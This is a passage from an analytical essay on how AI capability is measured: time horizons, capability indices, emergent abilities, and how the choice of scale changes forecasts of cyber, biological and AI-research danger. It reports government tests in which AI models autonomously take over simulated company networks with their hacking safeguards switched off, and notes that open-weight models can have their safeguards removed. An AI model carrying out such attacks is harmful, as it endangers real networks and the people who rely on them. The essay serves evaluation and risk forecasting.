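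Evaluators can therefore make strong assumptions and get equal steps in the odds of answering questions, or make weak ones and get only a ranking. Lewis places the ECI between these extremes and thinks it has the drawbacks of both.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes a more basic objection to psychometrics. He argues that whether differences in a mental ability can be equal at all is a factual question, and that psychologists usually assume the answer instead of testing it. Fitting a model doesn't test it, because the model would produce numbers even if the differences couldn't be equal. There are real tests, however. For example, if success depends only on ability minus difficulty, any two tasks must have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. Humans and AI models together fail this test on ARC-AGI and GPQA.

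Michell also noticed that the Rasch model's intervals come, oddly, from inconsistency, such as a student solving a hard question and then missing an easier one. If every student solved everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it, the results would show only an order. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when an AI model repeated a task, all its attempts had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeated attempts therefore add less information about intervals than the same number of independent attempts would.

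### How METR measures time horizons

METR expresses ability in hours instead of abstract units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses an estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits the equation

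P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here P is the chance that the AI model succeeds, t is the task's length in human working time, β is the slope, and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon. This is an IRT model that uses the logarithm of human time as a proxy for difficulty.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives 0.6 as the average slope in its early data. With that slope, an AI model with a two-hour horizon has these chances of success:

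| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model's 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes. These figures are not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter. They apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have results a computer can check.

METR's first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228. The number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The new mix of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

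AI models soon outgrew this version too, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

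The models did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model with a week-long time horizon on checkable tasks could therefore have a much shorter one on other work.

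### One dataset, a straight line or an exponential

In METR's data, unlike Epoch AI's, every AI model attempts almost every task, so the share of tasks a model completes nearly determines its horizon. Lewis found that each additional 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. If a model that scores 40% has a horizon of 15 minutes, a model that scores 46% would have a horizon of about 30 minutes.

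| Raw score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 15 minutes |
| 46% | 30 minutes |
| 52% | 1 hour |
| 58% | 2 hours |
| 64% | 4 hours |
| 70% | 8 hours |

If the best score rises by 12 points a year, a graph of scores shows a straight line, while a graph of horizons based on the same successes and failures shows a fourfold increase every year.

The 6 points follow from how METR spaced its tasks. The January 2026 tasks take from about one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling of a model's horizon would put about 6% more of the tasks within its reach. If every task had instead taken between 1 and 30 hours, with the same even spacing, a doubling would add about 20 points. The straight line in raw scores is therefore partly a product of the test's design. The horizon depends less on the spacing, which is one reason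 to prefer it to raw scores.

But hours are an odd unit of capability. METR measured a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from that one release would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. The table compares this gain with the progress from GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes.

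| Unit | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 289 | 426 |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Approximate points of raw score | 37 | 8 |

The exact figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and at the bottom of that range the release added only 25 minutes. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step was about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis's argument doesn't depend on this release, because the latest doubling of any quantity adds as much as everything before it. Anyone who equates capability with hours and accepts a doubling time of a few months has to accept that the last few months brought as much progress as all of AI's earlier history.

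The choice of unit would also change the distance from an optimum, if one were known. Suppose no system could have a horizon above 1,000 hours. An AI model with a 10-hour horizon would have covered 1% of the distance measured in hours, but 58% measured in doublings from a one-minute task.

Lewis offers an explanation of why horizons grow exponentially while scores rise steadily. A person's working time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty:

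time = c × 10^(difficulty − ability)

where c is a constant. A child who has not memorised the multiplication tables takes much longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8. An adult with no training might need weeks with a textbook for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour. Research on how long people take over test questions supports this pattern, since the times vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. If the equation is right, a steady rise in AI ability produces exponential growth in the horizon, and the exponential reflects how people slow down on hard tasks.

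The opposite reading is also possible. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. On that view, progress is exponential even though scores on ordinary tests rise steadily.

### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

An alternative to measuring capability in hours is to count doublings, as METR does when it uses a logarithmic axis in its graphs. Each doubling is an equal gain in ability only if a task's difficulty for an AI increases linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it.

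Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting difficulty follow any rising curve with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures. It was close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

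Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each AI model a Rasch ability as well as a horizon. After rescaling, the abilities almost matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's graph may therefore be a good measure of the odds of success on its tasks, even where the hours on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the graph's straight line should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours.

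For the strongest models, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. When METR (2026) fitted several other curves to the results for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR also tried changing all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had only improved. It fell because removing failures on easy tasks makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so the curve drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

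Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Rates of growth are therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Growth could still look slower than it is if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would seem too short.

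The growth rate on METR's tasks may also differ from the rate in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to project METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor would not affect the growth rate, but Naam says the gap is widening. If so, each doubling on METR's tasks corresponds to less than a doubling in the work these companies do.

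### The dispute over the 2024 acceleration

The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and several measures suggest that progress sped up around then. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in time horizons at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a group of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

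Epoch AI gives two explanations for why WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark doesn't let models use external tools, and developers have not recently focused on training for that kind of task. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

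Lewis suggests that the benchmarks themselves could have produced at least part of the acceleration. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them gives those abilities more weight on a single scale, so models that improve at them gain more points. The newer benchmarks also distinguish more sharply between models. Their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about 2 times without the statistical penalty that pulls the slopes together. WeirdML also fits this explanation, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and its tasks did not change when reasoning models arrived.

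METR's tasks contain a similar join, between single actions and series of actions. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single actions that take seconds, while most of the others require a series of actions. If an AI model's success rate on a single action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task that needs 20 of them in a row rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 36% (0.95²⁰). Steady improvement at single actions therefore looks much faster on the longer tasks. Lewis points out that METR's raw scores begin to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models finish the single actions and start on the longer tasks. If the ECI and the time horizon both contain a join of this kind, their agreement about 2024 isn't independent confirmation.

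Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. A real burst of progress in reasoning would also make reasoning benchmarks separate the models more sharply, so steeper slopes don't prove that the acceleration is an illusion. An analyst who cares mainly about programming might also count faster progress on long programming tasks as acceleration. The evidence that progress on programming and mathematics tests has sped up is good, but the size of the speedup depends on the scale, and the evidence is weak for other abilities.

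A cleaner test would give old and new models the same fixed set of tasks with similar slopes. This is getting harder because companies withdraw old models, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 horizons in January 2026.

Better statistics alone can't settle the question. Ho and colleagues showed with simulated data that their method could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, which would be a useful early warning if AI began to speed up AI research. But the dispute is over whether a detected change would come from the AI models or from a change in the benchmarks, and the simulation doesn't show which.

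### Thermometers and money

Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in line with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but still treats equal increases on the index as equally impressive. Lewis replies that this is like asking whether an IQ increase from 85 to 100 equals one from 130 to 145. The increases are equal because test designers defined the scale that way, and no separate measure of intelligence exists to check them against.

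The history of temperature offers some hope. Early thermometers had the same problem, because liquids don't expand evenly. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between, and nobody could tell which was right. Scientists compared instruments, kept those that agreed best, and improved their theories and thermometers together. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

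AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in attempting the same thing. They can test a model thousands of times without tiring it, reset it between tests, or remove parts of it to see what changes. Language models' losses also follow fairly regular laws. The close relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon might be an early sign that different measures of capability are converging.

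Lewis is less hopeful, because early thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas some measures of AI show linear progress and others show exponential progress. Researchers also have few fixed points, like the freezing and boiling of water, at which to check one measure of AI against another. Agreement between the ECI and the horizon is weaker evidence than agreement between two thermometer liquids, because both AI measures rely on logistic curves and similar kinds of test.

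Lewis considers money the least bad unit until there is a better theory. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, and a doubling of unemployment is easier to interpret than an ECI of 300. People assessing AI's danger to computer security can look at recorded attacks and insurance premiums without first agreeing on what capability means.

Money is a ratio scale, but it measures value, which depends on much besides capability. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026. Over a similar period, METR's studies of professional programmers first found that using AI slowed them down by about 20%, then that it sped them up by about 20%, though the later result has many caveats. Workers may need time to learn how to use a new model, and competition can lower the price of a model that has become more useful. Money also has no known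 maximum, so it can measure how much a new model is worth but not how far it is from optimal.

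## How the measure changes forecasts of cyber and biological danger

Suppose the best AI model scored 10% on a test of hacking skill last year and 20% this year. To forecast when models will reach 90%, a government has to assume that some quantity will keep growing at a steady rate, and the forecast depends on which quantity it chooses.

If the score keeps rising by 10 points a year, it will reach 90% in 7 years. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each year, it will take 4.4 years. The odds grew by a factor of 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4, when the score rose from 10% to 20%, and a score of 90% means odds of 9:1. On this assumption, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) rise in a straight line, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the score keeps doubling each year, so that its logarithm rises in a straight line, it will take 2.2 years.

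| Time from now | Steady rise in the score | Steady rise in the log-odds | Steady rise in the logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| 2 years | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| 3 years | 50% | 74% | Over 100% |
| 4 years | 60% | 87% | Over 100% |

The doubling has to stop during the third year, because no score can exceed 100%. Log-odds avoid that problem, but so do many other curves, and two scores aren't enough to choose between them. Next year's score may not help much either, because on a test with 100 tasks, a score of 36% has a margin of error of about 9 points in each direction, which covers all three forecasts. After two years the forecasts are far enough apart to tell which is right, but if it's the doubling forecast, models will already score 80%.

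### Why steady progress can look sudden

A cyberattack or a laboratory procedure often consists of many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an AI system faces 50 such steps, each with the same chance of success, and stops at its first failure.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |

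Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above. An evaluator who records only complete successes sees the system go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. An evaluator who counts completed steps sees the change coming earlier, because a system that completes 20 or 30 steps is clearly getting closer to completing them all.

Retrying failed steps has a similar effect. If a system has a 50% chance of completing a step on each try, and can try every step three times, it will complete all 50 steps about 0.1% of the time. With ten tries per step, it will succeed about 95% of the time. A system that learns to notice its mistakes and try again can therefore get much better at long tasks without becoming more likely to succeed on any single try.

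A forecaster can predict how reliably a system completes each step of a task and convert that into a chance of completing the whole task, but small errors in the prediction grow in the conversion. With 50 steps, 98.5% reliability per step gives a 47% chance of success, and 99.5% gives 78%. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and a system that can't do one of them will fail however reliable it is at the rest.

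### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit addition, that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On many tests, performance stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. This worried people who wanted to predict dangerous abilities, since tests on small models would give no warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often created the jump. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right, so the score behaves like the chance of completing a chain of steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on one large collection of tests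 appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similar rule.

Wei replied that partial credit is sometimes irrelevant, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct counterexample. On several tests, models performed at chance until their loss in predicting text fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The scoring rule therefore explains some jumps but probably not all of them.

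Wei's point is especially important for dangerous abilities. An attacker who completes 49 of 50 steps may do no harm, so complete success is the right outcome to worry about. But the rate of complete success is a poor measure to extrapolate from, because it stays at zero until the first success.

### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks without human help. It built its first such network, The Last Ones, with weak defences and divided the attack into 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

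AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps but did not complete the attack in any of its 10 attempts.

An evaluator who looked only at complete attacks would have seen no difference between Opus 4.6 and a model that failed at the first step. Its average of 16 completed steps was a much better warning. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model with that average would complete the attack about 22% of the time. Ten failures in a row would then happen about one time in twelve, so the lack of complete attacks was weak evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete one.

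Performance on the network kept improving without a new model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a second network, which the earlier version had never done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, as reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

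| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start, which made the network easier than AISI intended. There was also no security team trying to stop the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

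Every result on Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra was zero, so nobody could have extrapolated from them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

### The same two models on graded tests

The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks. One set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware and has four levels of difficulty. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* beside those for Zero Energy.

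| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

Depending on the test, GPT-6 Astra made no progress, doubled its predecessor's score, or went from complete failure to complete success. These results are compatible. A test on a single network has one level of difficulty, so a model can go from far below to far above that level in one release. A set of varied tasks spreads the same improvement over a range of scores, which makes the set more useful for extrapolation.

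Even the graded results are difficult to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones, so the labels don't match what was difficult for that model. The zeros at the Elite level, like the early zeros on Zero Energy, don't indicate whether the next model will solve none of the tasks or many of them.

### What cyber time horizons would have predicted

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. AISI uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that its cyber horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these figures and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes.

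*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a rough research note from July 2025, estimated that the best models of the time had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 6 minutes, and that this task length was doubling about every 5 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research later estimated a task length of about 3 hours for two models from February 2026, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

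The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so the table extends each trend to a 20-hour horizon. None of the groups published the resulting dates, and AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction.

| Source of the trend | Success rate | Starting point | Doubling time | Date of a 20-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 research note | 50% | 6 minutes, mid-2025 | 5 months | Autumn 2028 |
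| Lyptus Research | 50% | 3 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | Mid-2027 |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 80% | 16 minutes, September 2025 | 8 months | Late 2029 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 16 minutes, September 2025 | 4.7 months | Early 2028 |

All four dates were too late for AISI's networks. By May 2026 the later version of Mythos Preview was already completing The Last Ones more than half the time. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run on a harder network, more than a year before the earliest date for 80% success.

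Part of the error came from the test conditions. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures horizons, but it allowed up to 100 million on The Last Ones. It says the lower limit understates what models can do. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Progress also got faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were well above AISI's trend even with the lower limit. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could tell that these models had long horizons but not how long. The trend lines therefore became least reliable when the models' horizons approached the length of a real attack.

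The starting points differ even more than the doubling times. If the 6-minute and 3-hour horizons were on the same scale, the horizon would have grown 30-fold, or nearly five doublings, in about seven months. At the published rates, it should have doubled only about once. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, the estimates of human working time and the token limits. A forecaster can use either series to estimate a growth rate, but shouldn't join them into one line.

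### What a general index would have predicted

The ECI changed much less between these models than their results on Zero Energy did. GPT-6 Astra is only six to eight points above the leading group in Epoch AI's summer 2026 list. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol was six points behind Astra and had a 5% chance of taking over a network. If that network separated strong models from weak ones as sharply as the ARC-AGI puzzles do, Astra's chance would be about 16%. For Astra's chance to reach 95%, the network would have to separate them nearly five times as sharply as ARC-AGI does.

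An analyst relying on the ECI would therefore have expected Astra to be somewhat better at hacking, but not to go from never succeeding to always succeeding. The slopes that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks are little help in predicting success on a single network with one route through it.

### How far behind open models are

The choice of test also affects estimates of how long defenders have to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so defenders want to know when such models will match today's best closed ones. In June 2026 the leading open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on short tasks it matched closed models released 4 months earlier, but on The Last Ones it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier.

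The gap was wider still for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new.

GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026. If the gaps between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, an open-weight model would match it by about January 2027 on short tasks and by about April on network attacks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also warns that past gaps don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

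A weaker model may be more useful to an attacker with little money if it costs much less. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is about a seventieth of the Opus price.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

In biology, the choice of measure affects whether AI seems to have already passed a dangerous level. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also says that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory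 procedures and solving laboratory problems.

These scores do not show that a beginner with an AI model would be about as capable as an expert. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested this in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

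This result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that a trial of this size had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to roughly 22%. Results for individual tasks are more informative, as is the number of steps completed in a cyberattack. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

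Even a modest effect on each task could matter over a whole procedure. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. If the effect on each task were at the lower end of the plausible range, AI would cut the chance of completing all three by more than half.

Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and models working alone often did better than novices using them. Question tests therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to work on a computer, but they are a worse guide to laboratory work, where a beginner also has to handle materials correctly and notice when something has gone wrong.

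A trial with human participants takes months to run and publish, so its results always describe older models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, describes a similar experience with hacking. Novices, and even people with some technical background, found RAND's harder security challenges very difficult when they had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. People with no expertise can now solve all of them by having AI agents do the work.

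The change in cybersecurity was so quick partly because an agent can carry out every step on a computer. A model as capable in biology would still need a person or a robot to do the physical work. The laboratory trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn typical novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about models from late 2026, and it didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists.

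### Best case, cost and number of attempts

Most benchmark scores are averages, but an attacker may need only one success. An AI system that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has an average score of 1%, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Those 100 attempts would cost $16,800 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Repeated attempts are often not independent, however. A system with a 1% average success rate might succeed every time against one target in 100 and never against the others. Retrying a target after a failure would then achieve nothing, but a criminal who doesn't mind which company to rob could try each of the 100 once and be certain to succeed against one.

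Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 5% chance of getting caught, which ends the campaign. The system with a 1% chance of success per attempt then has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how AI would affect the number of attacks each attacker attempts per year. Some thought AI would raise the number a lot by speeding up the slowest technical work. Others thought the risk of detection would keep it down. They disagreed most about the most capable AI systems.

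In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much models gain from more computation. They gave models far larger token budgets than usual on most of the benchmarks and let them submit many answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
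| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Any single score on those tasks therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Newer models also tended to gain more from high token limits, so evaluators who keep the limit low and fixed may increasingly underestimate progress. The team recommends publishing the whole curve of performance against computation. The low end of the curve is relevant to attackers with little money, and the high end to governments and large criminal groups.

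On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. A hacker usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, so tests without feedback may underestimate the danger of cyberattacks.

For these reasons Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks. AI agents would get enough money to overcome incidental obstacles, and human help where necessary. In the first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, including only $25 for developing the app. The researchers told Apple four weeks before publishing the result, because app stores may soon receive large numbers of such submissions.

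One success shows that something is possible, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it isn't. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A single success doesn't show how often a typical user would succeed, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend also reporting the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts.

### Why thresholds name a task

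AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities that trigger extra precautions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

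Neither condition refers to an optimum, because a model's distance from optimal doesn't determine how dangerous it is. If researchers discovered that the best possible hacker would be ten times as effective as they had thought, every AI model would be further from optimal, but no network would be safer. A model can also be far from optimal and still be good enough to shut down a hospital.

The usual measures of headroom would be confusing here. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, so it has no headroom left on that test. It scored 0% on FrontierCyber's Elite tasks, so it has all of its headroom left on those. Neither score is enough to determine whether the model meets the threshold.

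Even when the task is named, evaluators have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well defended. Before Astra's release, OpenAI could say only that preliminary tests did not rule out the Critical level. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI says its results on Zero Energy support the rating for both Astra models. Someone who thinks a well-defended target must have a security team watching it could reasonably disagree, because Zero Energy had none.

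The threshold also moves as defences improve. If companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, a network that counts as well defended in 2026 may count as weak in 2028. Evaluators therefore need a fixed set of targets to compare models over time and an up-to-date set to measure the current danger.

### General scores as early warning

The best argument for using general indices to forecast danger is that dangerous abilities often come with general ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that models are getting better at hacking as a by-product of progress in programming and in working independently, rather than because developers train them for it. Growth rates support this view, since AISI estimates that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software tasks.

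General scores also have practical advantages. Benchmark results for new models are usually public within days, while AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. An index can keep rising after a specialised test saturates, and AISI's set of hacking tasks is nearly saturated. An index can also draw attention to a model before anyone has built a test for the relevant danger.

These are good reasons to use a general index to decide which models to test first and how urgently, but not to decide that a model is safe. The ECI would have been little help in predicting that models would go from never taking over Zero Energy to always doing so in a single release. The argument is even weaker for biology, because a general index includes no laboratory work.

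AISI plans to test other companies' models, so it can soon check how well the argument holds for hacking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. If hacking skill mostly follows general ability, Fable with its safeguards off should also take over Zero Energy. If it repeatedly fails, OpenAI's models probably have a more specialised skill that the ECI doesn't measure.

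## How the measure changes forecasts of AI research done by AI

AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous because better models could help build still better ones. Their hacking skill, biological knowledge and other abilities could then improve faster than people can test models or prepare defences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a threshold for this danger. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

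Saying that the pace has doubled requires choosing a unit of progress. The table shows how much 2025 and 2026 differ under each of seven measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, Anthropic's models only | It summarises the models' scores on hundreds of benchmarks. | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
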